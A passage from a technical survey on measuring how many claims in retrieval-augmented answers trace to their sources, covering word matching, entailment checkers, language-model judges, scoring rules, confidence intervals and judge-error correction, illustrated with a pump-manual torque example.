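An answer with a wrong number can still match its source. The pump manual passage has 21 words and therefore 17 5-grams. If the model copies the whole passage but writes 85 instead of 60 for stainless housings, five of the 5-grams contain the changed number and the other 12 still match. The overlap is 12/17, or 0.706, so the program keeps the passage. Changing "60 Nm" to "60 lb-ft" gives the same score, although 60 lb-ft is about 81 Nm.

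In general, a passage of 21 words or more passes the check even if one word has been changed. Dropping a "not" breaks only four 5-grams, so a passage with that change passes if it has 18 words or more. The check is much stricter with short passages. If the model had copied only "For stainless housings use 60 Nm" and changed the number, neither of the two 5-grams would have matched.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 helps, because a passage with one changed word then passes only if it has at least 55 words. But it also lowered the share of passages that passed the filter in Kabra and colleagues' tests from 91% to 81%.

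Copying errors of this kind should be rare, because the prompt instructs the model to copy exactly. A bigger problem is that the model writes the answer after the check, and no step compares the finished answer with the sources before the user sees it.

Word matching also doesn't use the question, so an exact copy of the manual's 85 Nm sentence scores 1.0 even when the user has a stainless unit. It also finds no match for a correct conversion to lb-ft. Kabra and colleagues say EvidenT is not meant for heavily paraphrased answers.

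EvidenT uses word matching partly because it is fast. The system took about 12 seconds per query, compared with 10 for the ordinary assistant, and the matching added almost no time. Another reason is that many models for comparing meaning were trained on image captions and general-purpose sentences, which look very little like a company's internal documents.

### Entailment models

A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text must also accept the claim. An entailment model reads the two together and estimates the probability of three verdicts. For the manual's sentence "For stainless housings use 60 Nm", the right verdicts would be:

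- **Entailment:** "The torque for stainless housings is 60 Nm."
- **Contradiction:** "The torque for stainless housings is 85 Nm."
- **Neutral:** "The housing bolts need threadlocker."

A claim counts as supported only if the source entails it. The traceable-fact ratio therefore counts both the wrong torque and the unmentioned threadlocker as unsupported, although a mechanic would need to know about the wrong torque more urgently.

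Researchers built small entailment checkers to avoid running a large language model on every claim. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) checks RAG answers with compact, freely available models, including one that scores how relevant the retrieved text is and another that tests for entailment. It produces a single score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off below which an answer fails. It also uses the user's question, which could restore the missing word "stainless" in the pump example. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is another small checker, and Bespoke Labs released a version with 7 billion parameters.

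*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared checkers of this kind with larger models on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about news stories. People labeled whether the sources fully supported each claim. The table shows how many unsupported claims each method caught, and how often it was right when it flagged a claim as unsupported.

| Method | Caught, books | Caught, news | Right when it flagged, books | Right when it flagged, news |
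|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (entailment, 355 million parameters) | 62% | 55% | 27% | 38% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (entailment, 7 billion parameters) | 60% | 43% | 30% | 75% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 70% | 57% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book or most of the articles | 18% | 29% | 68% | 61% |

GPT-4o with retrieved passages did better than the entailment models on most of these measures. Giving a model the full source text worked badly; GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than four in five of the unsupported claims about books.

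Entailment models usually score a long document in pieces. AlignScore's pieces were about 350 tokens long, or a few paragraphs, and it did best when only the most supportive piece counted. This is risky with a manual, because a general rule and its exception may fall into different pieces. The piece with the rule then sets the score, and the exception can't lower it.

The model can also miss small changes within one piece, because it gives a single probability for the text and claim as a whole, and no separate step compares numbers, units or negations. A claim that matches the source in everything but the unit might still score above the cut-off. Bespoke-MiniCheck's best cut-off was only 0.5, so the model could accept a claim that it rated only slightly more likely to be supported than not.

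Larger language models have since taken over much of this work, often with a small entailment model as a quick first pass. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses RoBERTa-large-MNLI, an entailment model with about 365 million parameters, to check whether an answer states a known fact. If it returns "entailment", the fact counts as stated. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B checks the answer. If Llama finds the fact but the small model returned "contradiction", a third model decides.

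| Model that settled the fact | Share of facts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI | 27.6% | 0.36 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 1.91 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, as tie-breaker | 1.0% | 2.35 seconds |

The small model, RoBERTa, saves time, but no other model checks the facts it accepts. Llama's prompt requires numbers and dates to match exactly, but this doesn't catch a wrong one in a fact that RoBERTa has already accepted.

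### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. Kabra and colleagues print a typical prompt, which contains the source text, the claim and three worked examples. The judge must return a label (yes, partial or no), a reason, and a confidence between 0 and 1. In one of the examples, a command deletes a user but keeps the audit logs, according to the source. The claim is that the command erases all the user's data without a trace, and the correct label is "no".

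A prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a long prompt in which the judge must restate the claim, quote the relevant sentences and work through any conflicts between them. The judge then decides, without using outside knowledge, whether the text strongly implies the entire claim. They compared this with a short prompt from earlier work that has the judge label a statement true or false given the context.

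On a sample of the news claims, GPT-4o, given five retrieved passages, caught 55% of the unsupported claims with the long prompt and 23% with the short one. However, GPT-4.1 Mini caught slightly more unsupported book claims with the short prompt. A judge that catches fewer unsupported claims usually produces a higher ratio, so developers could improve their score just by simplifying the judge's instructions.

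Language model judges cost more than word matching but much less than human annotators. GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages cost about $0.12 per claim for the books, compared with $1.65 for human annotators, and about $0.04 per claim for the news stories, compared with $2.41.

#### Agreement with people

Robertson and colleagues had nine master's and doctoral students check whether answers stated particular facts. Their three-model check agreed with the students 87.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo as a single judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak baseline because it was already old by then.

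Kabra and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between a judge's ratings and those of human experts. However, the task was to rate whether passages were relevant to a query, which often takes more specialist knowledge than deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

People also disagree with one another. The five annotators of the news claims reached an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.68 on claims where none of them felt unsure and 0.38 on the rest. Some disagreements were mistakes, and others were reasonable differences in reading. An evaluator can correct a ratio for a judge's known errors only if the human labels used to find those errors are reliable.

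#### Damaging correct answers step by step

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), avoided some of this uncertainty by creating the errors themselves. For each of 100 general-knowledge questions, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the reference answer and then four versions with more and more mistakes.

One answer about American Independence Day appears in versions with increasingly serious errors. The mildest version dates the Declaration of Independence to August 5 instead of July 4. In the worst, the colonies escape Spanish rule and the holiday is "an unofficial event". A good scoring method should give each version a lower score than the one before.

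Gharsallah and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked the damage using a correlation, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Six open models that judged the whole answer had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit that splits answers into claims and checks each against the reference, had a correlation of −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini as its model.

Those figures mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model. Llama 3.3 70B allows a fairer comparison because the team used it with both methods. It scored −0.74 as a judge of whole answers. When it only split the answers into claims, which an entailment model then checked, the score was −0.83.

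Part of the gap is expected, because the share of correct claims falls as the number of errors rises. But splitting also did better when only the order of the five versions counted, at −0.94 compared with −0.86. This supports checking technical answers claim by claim. A judge that grades a whole maintenance procedure can easily treat one wrong torque value as a minor flaw.

The test has limits for anyone working from manuals. The checkers compared answers with short reference answers, so they never had to find the right passage in a long document. Some of the planted errors also left the main point of an answer intact.

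#### Typical mistakes

Metropolitansky and Larson read 120 wrong verdicts by GPT-4o. Several kinds of mistake would matter in a workshop.

- **Skipping part of a claim.** One claim was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine. The judge noted that the evidence covered only the member states, then accepted the whole claim. A judge could likewise confirm the "60" in "60 lb-ft" and pass over the unit.
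- **Using outside knowledge.** The judge accepted a claim that Nvidia works with other "tech giants". The articles named Alphabet and Oracle as partners but did not describe them that way. With a pump manual, a judge might accept the threadlocker because mechanics often use it.
- **Losing a heading.** A claim about falling Nike sales in North America was supported, but "North America" appeared only in a heading several lines above the relevant sentence. The judge received a summary without the heading and rejected the claim. The same could happen with a torque table.

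Gharsallah and colleagues raise a further concern, which they did not test: a judge built like the answering model may share its blind spots.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably skip fewer details, but even a stronger judge can't use a heading that is missing from its input.

#### Asking the question again

A language model can also test a citation by answering the original question again from only the cited lines, rather than by judging the citation directly. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* describes this method. If the answer changes, the cited lines were not enough to produce the original answer. About half of the citations that models supplied for their own answers failed this test.

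The test works well for finding citations that omit essential information, but it can't show that the cited lines are the right ones. Given only the manual's first sentence, a model asked about the stainless pump would probably answer 85 Nm again, so the wrong answer would pass.

### Looking claims up in structured records

Some facts are stored in separate fields, so they can be compared exactly. A pump database might have one field for the housing material, one for the torque and one for the unit. A program could then tell 60 from 85 and Nm from lb-ft without interpreting any prose. Turning the claim into the right query is harder. If the query leaves out "stainless", the database returns 85 Nm and the program accepts the wrong answer.

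KGHaluBench, a benchmark by Robertson and colleagues, uses Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a person and a place of birth. The model being tested has to describe a randomly chosen entity in about 200 words, including three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these could be his occupation, place of birth and children. The model has no documents to work from, so the benchmark tests parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

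The check first compares the answer with the entity's Wikipedia description. Answers that seem to describe something else score zero. For the rest, a model turns each of the three Wikidata facts into a sentence, and the three-model check described above looks for that sentence in the answer. Because this last step also relies on language models to compare texts, it can make the same mistakes with numbers and negations.

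It also works in the opposite direction from the traceable-fact ratio, starting with facts from the records and looking for them in the answer. An overview that got all three details right would therefore receive full marks even if it also invented an Academy Award.

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a system that uses structured lookup to answer maintenance questions about machines such as pumps and turbofan engines. The system divides sensor readings and maintenance logs into short periods, called episodes, and gives each an identifier. An episode's record holds values such as mean vibration and hours since the last service. The system also has a knowledge graph of 63 ways equipment can fail, with the associated sensors and recommended repairs.

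The model has to cite the episode and the values it used. A program then makes two separate checks:

- **Citation check:** the episode exists, it contains the named values, and any file and row number given are correct.
- **Claim check:** the individual claims in the explanation agree with the episode record or the knowledge graph.

For the full system, 89% of answers passed the citation check with either GPT-4o-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, but the claim check confirmed only 67% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 74% of Claude's.

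When the system enforced valid citations, the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that passed the citation check rose from 62% to 83%, while the share of confirmed claims rose only from 51% to 59%. The smaller gain in confirmed claims is about what one would expect, because the requirement gave the model no new information about the machine.

In one of the paper's examples, a machine's mean vibration over 24 hours was 39.26. An answer that cited the right episode and field but gave the value as 93.26 would pass the citation check, as would one stating that the vibration was *not* 39.26. The claim check should catch both errors. Neither check could catch a wrong unit, because the printed record gives no unit for the vibration.

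Records can be wrong too. In another printed example, the answer is that the same machine had two types of error in that period, but the reference label stored with the answer is 0. A program that checked the answer against the label would reject it, while one that used the value quoted in the explanation would accept it.

Lookups are easy once the records exist, but building the records takes work. Shyalika and colleagues had to draw on failure specifications curated by experts and then check the resulting 1,004 links, 96% of which they judged valid. A company with only a PDF manual would first have to extract the manual's tables, and an extraction error would affect every later check.

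### Following a claim through several steps

All of these methods compare a finished answer with its sources, but some systems write intermediate texts first. To summarize a book, for example, a system may summarize each chapter and then combine the summaries. If the final text contains an unsupported claim, a developer needs to know which step introduced it.

Metropolitansky and Larson's system, VeriTrail, finds this step by working backwards. It needs a record of every intermediate text and which texts the model used to write it. For each claim in the final answer, it repeats the following procedure.

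1. It splits the texts used to write the answer into numbered sentences.
2. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that some part of the claim is true or false, and returns their numbers and a summary. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation.
3. A judge labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
4. VeriTrail moves back to the texts from which the model wrote those texts, and checks again.

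After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, VeriTrail traces back only from the texts that supplied evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it traces back from all the texts it just checked, in case the model missed evidence. It stops when it reaches the original sources or after a set number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

Suppose a system summarizes each page of the pump manual and then combines the summaries into a short maintenance guide. One summary has both torque values, but the guide has only "Tighten all housing bolts to 85 Nm". When the user asks about a stainless unit, the system answers 85 Nm from the guide.

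A checker that compared the answer with the guide would find the answer fully supported. VeriTrail would then check the page summary, which contradicts the claim. Because the guide was the last text to support the claim, VeriTrail would identify the step that produced the guide as the likely origin of the error.

VeriTrail catches more unsupported claims when it needs fewer rejections to stop the search, but it also raises more false alarms. With one rejection, it caught 87% of the unsupported claims about books and 90% of those about news, but only 44% and 55% of its flags were correct. With three rejections, it caught 71% and 56%, and 76% and 85% of its flags were correct. A company checking safety procedures might accept the extra false alarms, since a person can review a flagged claim but is less likely to look at one that passed.

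VeriTrail traced most of the unsupported claims it detected to steps before the last one. In the book summaries, about a third came from the final summary and the rest from earlier summaries. In the news answers, which were produced by a longer process called GraphRAG, 22% came from the final step.

These shares are less certain than the detection rates. The human annotators labeled whether the sources supported each claim, but not where an error began. So Metropolitansky and Larson could test only whether different versions of VeriTrail traced errors to similar steps, and the versions mostly did.

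The search can also lose details. When the evidence comes from an intermediate text, the judge receives the model's summary of the selected sentences instead of the sentences themselves. If that summary drops a unit or a "not", the judge cannot detect the omission. For original sources, VeriTrail gives the judge the full text.

VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, close to the price of human annotation, and $0.06 to $0.14 with cheaper models. An ordinary RAG system gains little from VeriTrail's extra steps because it generates its answer in one step and has no intermediate texts to search.

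## How the ratio is calculated

Once a checker has a verdict for every claim, the score for one answer is a fraction:

traceable-fact ratio = (claims that the source set supports) ÷ (all claims checked)

Evaluators still have to decide how strictly to judge support, whether to give credit for partial support, and how to combine many answers into one score. These decisions can change which of two answers or two systems ranks higher.

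### Scoring the pump answers

In the pump example, Answer A gives 85 Nm for a stainless unit, and Answer B gives the correct value, 60 Nm. The table shows the scores for both answers under three sets of rules.

| Claim | Strict, claims as worded | Unit conversions allowed | Conversions allowed and claims decontextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bolts are M12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A: Tighten to 85 Nm | Yes | Yes | No |
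| A: Re-check after 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A: 85 Nm is about 63 lb-ft | No | Yes | Yes |
| A: Apply threadlocker | No | No | No |
| **Answer A** | **3/5** | **4/5** | **3/5** |
| B: Tighten to 60 Nm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: 60 Nm is about 44 lb-ft | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Answer B** | **1/2** | **2/2** | **2/2** |

Under the strict rules, Answer A scores 60% and Answer B scores 50%, even though Answer A is wrong. Answer B makes only two claims, and one of them counts as unsupported because it involves a unit conversion. If conversions are allowed, Answer B scores higher than Answer A. Decontextualising the claims restores the word "stainless" to the torque instruction, which reduces Answer A's count of supported claims by one.

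Answer A scores 3/5 in both the first and the last column. It loses a point for a harmless conversion under the strict rules in the first column, and for the wrong torque in the last. Someone who saw only "60%" couldn't tell which had happened. Answer A also gets credit for the re-check in every column, although it leaves out "of operation". A grader who noticed the omission would take off another point in each column.

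### What graders accept as support

Published graders differ in how they treat claims like the conversion and the threadlocker. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on questions about the emails of simulated workplace projects. Its prompt instructs the judge to mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported. The conversion would probably pass, and the threadlocker might too if the judge classes it as ordinary workshop practice.

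*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges find a single flaw planted in a generated conversation. A grader first checks that a reference document supports everything else in the conversation. It accepts paraphrases and reasonable inferences, including inferences that combine several statements, but rejects extrapolation, so it would accept the conversion and reject the threadlocker claim. The grader also skips claims that something is absent unless the document directly contradicts them, so a claim such as "the manual gives no torque for titanium housings" could lower a score but not raise it.

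Other definitions are stricter. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, counts a claim as supported only if at least one passage supports it beyond debate. Taken literally, this definition excludes claims that follow only from two passages combined. The annotator who rejected the sesame milk recipe applied a similarly strict standard.

Graders also differ on partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared test of RAG systems at TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US standards institute NIST. Assessors compared each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited, and gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weights for the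 following year's test.

Human assessors and GPT-4o each labeled the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage from scratch. The label counts that Thakur and colleagues print give these scores under different rules:

| Credit for partial support | Human assessors | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 46.1% | 5.3 points |
| Half | 53.1% | 64.1% | 11.0 points |
| Full | 65.3% | 82.0% | 16.7 points |

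The rule changes the human score by almost 25 points, with the same answers. It also changes how much GPT-4o seems to differ from the assessors, because GPT-4o chose "partial support" 2,421 times and the assessors chose it 1,652 times.

Sutradhar and colleagues also give half credit when the retrieved text is related to a claim but doesn't fully confirm it. Their grader might give Answer A half a point for the re-check. If it also accepted the conversion, rejected the threadlocker and took the claims as worded, Answer A would get 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, despite being wrong.

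### From single answers to a whole system

A system's score can be the average of its answers' ratios or a single ratio for all its claims pooled. Suppose a system gives nine short answers with two claims each, all traceable, and one long answer with 20 claims, of which 10 are traceable. The average is 95%, but the pooled ratio is 28/38, or 74%. The average describes a typical answer. The pooled ratio is the chance that a claim picked at random from all the answers is traceable, so a few long answers can dominate it.

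*FActScore* calculates the fraction of supported facts in each answer, then averages those fractions. *OpenFActScore* describes the same score as the number of supported facts divided by the number of generated facts, which sounds like pooling the facts from all answers before dividing. An evaluator who reimplemented the score from that description alone could get a different result from the same verdicts.

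Some evaluators instead report the share of answers in which every claim has support. The invented system would score 90%. This measure suits maintenance procedures, where one bad step can spoil the whole answer, but it penalises long answers heavily.

An answer with no claims has no ratio, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happens when a splitter finds nothing to check, as VeriScore did with some of the medical answers, and when a model declines to answer. The evaluator has to leave such answers out or give them an arbitrary score. If a system declines 20 of 100 questions and averages 90% on the other 80, its score is 90% if the refusals are left out, 72% if they count as zero and 92% if they count as perfect.

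*FActScore* leaves abstentions out. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a study of questions about long documents, also excludes them, on the grounds that a refusal needs no evidence. Excluding them could reward a model for refusing too often, so the study separately measures how well the model recognises unanswerable questions. *CoLoTa* (2025), a benchmark about little-known people and things, reports an answer rate, the share of questions the model answers, alongside its other scores.

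An answer rate still doesn't show whether the refusals were sensible. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, recorded whether the search step had found all the passages needed. They counted a response as appropriate in two cases: the search had failed and the model declined, or the search had succeeded and the model answered correctly. These are the results for three small models on Natural Questions with the same search method:

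| Model | Correct answers | Refusals | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 24.3% | 35.5% | 49.6% |

The three models gave almost the same share of correct answers, but Apertus rarely declined to answer when it lacked the passages it needed. Qwen would get no direct credit for the questions it sensibly declined if the traceable-fact ratio left out refusals.

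### Side remarks and the claim that answers the question

The basic formula weights every claim equally, which *OpenFActScore* lists among FActScore's assumptions. But a mechanic who asks for a torque value cares far more about that value than about the claim that the bolts are M12.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, measured how much side remarks affect a comparison of four systems, including their own, QEMem. The systems store notes from long conversations and use them to answer questions later. For 240 questions, a judge checked every claim in the answers against the original conversations and separated core claims, which make up the final answer, from explanations and other additions.

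| System | Claims per answer | Claims with support | Answers with every claim supported | Answers with every core claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 4.90 | 91.2% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| MemR³ | 5.75 | 92.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| QEMem | 2.73 | 89.6% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| SimpleMem | 2.38 | 93.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

When all claims counted, the best system scored 20 points higher than the worst. The gap fell to 6.5 points when only core claims counted, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. NEMORI and MemR³ had scored lower mostly because of their explanations, which often contained wrong dates, attributed things to the wrong person or added unsupported details.

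Differences in answer length account for much of the original gap. If each claim were supported or unsupported independently of the others, an answer with 5.75 claims, each with a 92.5% chance of being supported, would be fully supported about 64% of the time. The same calculation gives 64% for NEMORI, 74% for QEMem and 85% for SimpleMem, all within about four points of the measured figures. QEMem scores 15.5 points higher than NEMORI on fully supported answers, even though a smaller share of its individual claims were supported.

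The verdicts are somewhat uncertain. A single model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all the answers, and when Li and colleagues checked 29 disputed cases by hand, they found nine wrong judgments.

In the pump example, scoring just the core claim separates the two answers completely only when the claim includes its context. "Tighten to 85 Nm" is traceable as worded, so Answer A would get 1/1. If the claim also includes the detail that the housing is stainless, Answer A gets 0/1 and Answer B gets 1/1.

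Side remarks still matter when someone may act on them. A mechanic who asked about torque might also follow the instruction "apply threadlocker". Reporting the core score next to the ratio for all claims is therefore useful.

### Omissions and answer length

The traceable-fact ratio measures precision, which here is the share of the facts stated in an answer that can be traced to the source documents. It doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. The *FActScore* paper warns that a model can get a higher score by stating fewer facts or by abstaining too often. A developer could therefore raise the ratio simply by shortening the answers.

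The counterpart that does register omissions is recall:

recall = (required facts that the answer states) ÷ (all required facts)

To calculate recall, someone first has to list the required facts, usually from a reference answer. The Cessna answer that left out the master switch could have had perfect precision if every step it included had been traceable, but the omission would still have lowered its recall.

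Sutradhar and colleagues report both kinds of measure for two systems on four sets of questions. Support in the retrieved emails ranged from 88% to 93%, while "completeness", the share of the reference answer's points that the system covered, ranged from 41% to 67%. On questions about a billing project, the two systems scored 93% and 91% for support but 61% and 43% for completeness, so they would look almost equally good if only support were reported.

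Recall also depends on which facts count as required. Upadhyay and colleagues divide the facts on a topic into "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are useful but not required. Their main measure is the share of vital facts that the answer fully states. For the stainless pump, the required facts could be the 60 Nm torque and the re-check after 24 hours of operation. Answer B states only the torque. Answer A gets the torque wrong but gives the re-check, omitting only the words "of operation". Each answer would have a recall of 1/2. If only the torque is vital, Answer B scores 1/1 and Answer A scores 0/1.

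Setting a target number of supported facts, *K*, discourages short answers and takes less work than listing the required facts. *FactCorrector* defines recall as the number of supported facts divided by *K*, with a maximum of 1, and combines it with precision into a score called F1@K. This score doesn't distinguish required facts from other supported ones. If we allow conversions and take claims as worded, Answer A has four supported facts and Answer B has two. At *K* = 2, Answer B scores 1.00 and Answer A scores 0.89. At *K* = 4, Answer A still scores 0.89 although it is wrong, and Answer B drops to 0.67. Answer A scores higher partly because its statement that the bolts are M12 counts as a supported fact.

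#### Precision and recall for citations

Research on citations uses the same two words differently. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for answers with citations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) summarizes its two citation measures:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences in the answer that their cited passages entail.
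- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that help to support their sentences.

Suppose Answer B has two sentences. The first gives 60 Nm and cites both the right manual page and an irrelevant sales brochure. The second gives the conversion and cites nothing. Citation recall is 1/2 because citations support one of the two sentences. Citation precision is also 1/2 because one of the two citations supports the sentence it is attached to. Removing the brochure would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged.

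Despite its name, citation recall is close to the traceable-fact ratio. Both divide by what the answer contains, so neither falls when the answer omits a vital fact. The main differences are that citation recall counts sentences instead of claims and checks them only against the cited passages.

ALCE's entailment model could not detect partial support, so it scored citation precision lower than human evaluators did. The TREC tests give half credit for partial support and count any sentence without a citation as unsupported.

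### Confidence intervals

A ratio from a sample of questions only estimates how the system would do on similar questions. Claims from the same answer are not independent evidence, because if the search step retrieves the wrong page, most of those claims may fail together.

Suppose 100 answers contain 10 claims each and 80% of the claims are traceable. Treating the 1,000 claims as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. If the claims in each answer were always either all traceable or all untraceable, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be about ±8 points. For most real systems, the interval is probably between these two.

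Evaluators can deal with this by resampling whole questions, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims from each question drawn, and calculate the ratio again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

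If many questions concern the same manual, their answers may also succeed or fail together, so resampling whole manuals can be safer. Li and colleagues resampled whole conversations in some of their comparisons for this reason, although they had only ten conversations.

The intervals are often wide. For example, QEMem's 15.5-point lead over NEMORI had a 95% interval from 7.2 to 24.2 points. In a test of that size, a difference of two or three points would be very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

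### Correcting for judge error

Resampling questions doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict. Evaluators can estimate this bias by having people label a sample of claims, called the calibration set, and comparing their labels with the judge's. Two figures describe the judge's accuracy:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects.

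The judge's observed ratio combines correct and mistaken acceptances:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true ratio gives:

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true ratio gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same algebra for language model judges.

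Suppose a judge accepts 80% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. That specificity is realistic, since GPT-4o matched it on the book claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's tests. The corrected ratio is:

(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.77

Of 1,000 claims, about 769 would be supported, and the judge would accept 731 of those. It would also accept 69 of the 231 unsupported claims, for a total of 800 accepted claims.

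The correction can also raise a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overrate poor systems and underrate good ones. The judge in this example overrates systems whose true ratio is below about 86% and underrates those above it. A system whose claims were all traceable would score 95% before correction, because the judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in 20.

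#### How precise the corrected score is

The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that accounts for all three sources of error. In the formula below, *n* is the number of claims the judge scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the calibration set.

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) ÷ *n* + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *m*₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

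With 1,000 scored claims and 100 calibration claims of each kind, the example gives 77% with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 84%. The uncorrected 80% would have had an interval of ±2.5 points, which is narrower because it ignores the judge's mistakes. The largest source of uncertainty in this example is the sensitivity estimate, so labeling more supported claims would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to find out where extra labels are most useful.

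This formula treats claims as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, combines the correction with resampling to estimate how often items from different reviewers are similar. On a calibration set labeled by people, its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each paper, draws new plausible values for sensitivity and specificity, and applies the correction. An evaluator of technical answers could do the same with questions or manuals in place of papers.

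A weak judge can make the raw score badly misleading. von Däniken and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers to questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, were correct. It accepted 88% to 94% of the correct answers but also 32% to 43% of the incorrect ones. As a result, its raw success rate was 52% to 57%, compared with 25% to 33% in the paper's main results. Applying the correction to the judge's figures gives 31% to 32%. The paper's calibration table lists the true rate as 21%, which is inconsistent with the error rates beside it. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, because an answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct.

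Having this judge label many more answers barely helped. With 200 answers labeled by the reference standard, the interval for the success rate of one system was 12.5 points wide. Adding 5,000 answers labeled only by the judge reduced it to 11.5 points.

In the TREC test, the human labels were open to doubt. The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. An independent person then re-examined 537 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors, so correcting GPT-4o to match those assessors could have made the score less accurate.

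#### Comparing two systems

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every system saves work, but it is safe only if those rates are the same for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

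| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4 points, was entirely on the wrong side of zero. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and real error rates when it is small. PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them, giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable. Its estimate had the correct sign here but still exaggerated the lead.

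Something similar could happen with traceability if a judge is more lenient towards one system's writing style, or towards long answers that repeat the manual's wording. Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each system before deciding whether to share them across systems. He also asks evaluators to state whether a score is corrected, how many human labels they used and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. If the judge is poor, he advises weakening the conclusion instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

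## Rates measured in technical and professional question answering

If an evaluator generates the documents from a list of known facts, a program can compare each answer with the list, and no judge is needed. Roig (2026) tested 35 language models with downloadable weights this way in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Most studies of technical and professional questions are much smaller and count different things.

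### Documents generated from known facts

Roig calls the method RIKER. It has three steps.

1. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts about them.
2. Templates turn the database records into readable documents. No language model helps to write them.
3. The program generates questions from the same database, so it knows both the right answers and what the documents leave out.

A new random seed produces a new set of documents, so an evaluator can always test models on material they haven't seen in training.

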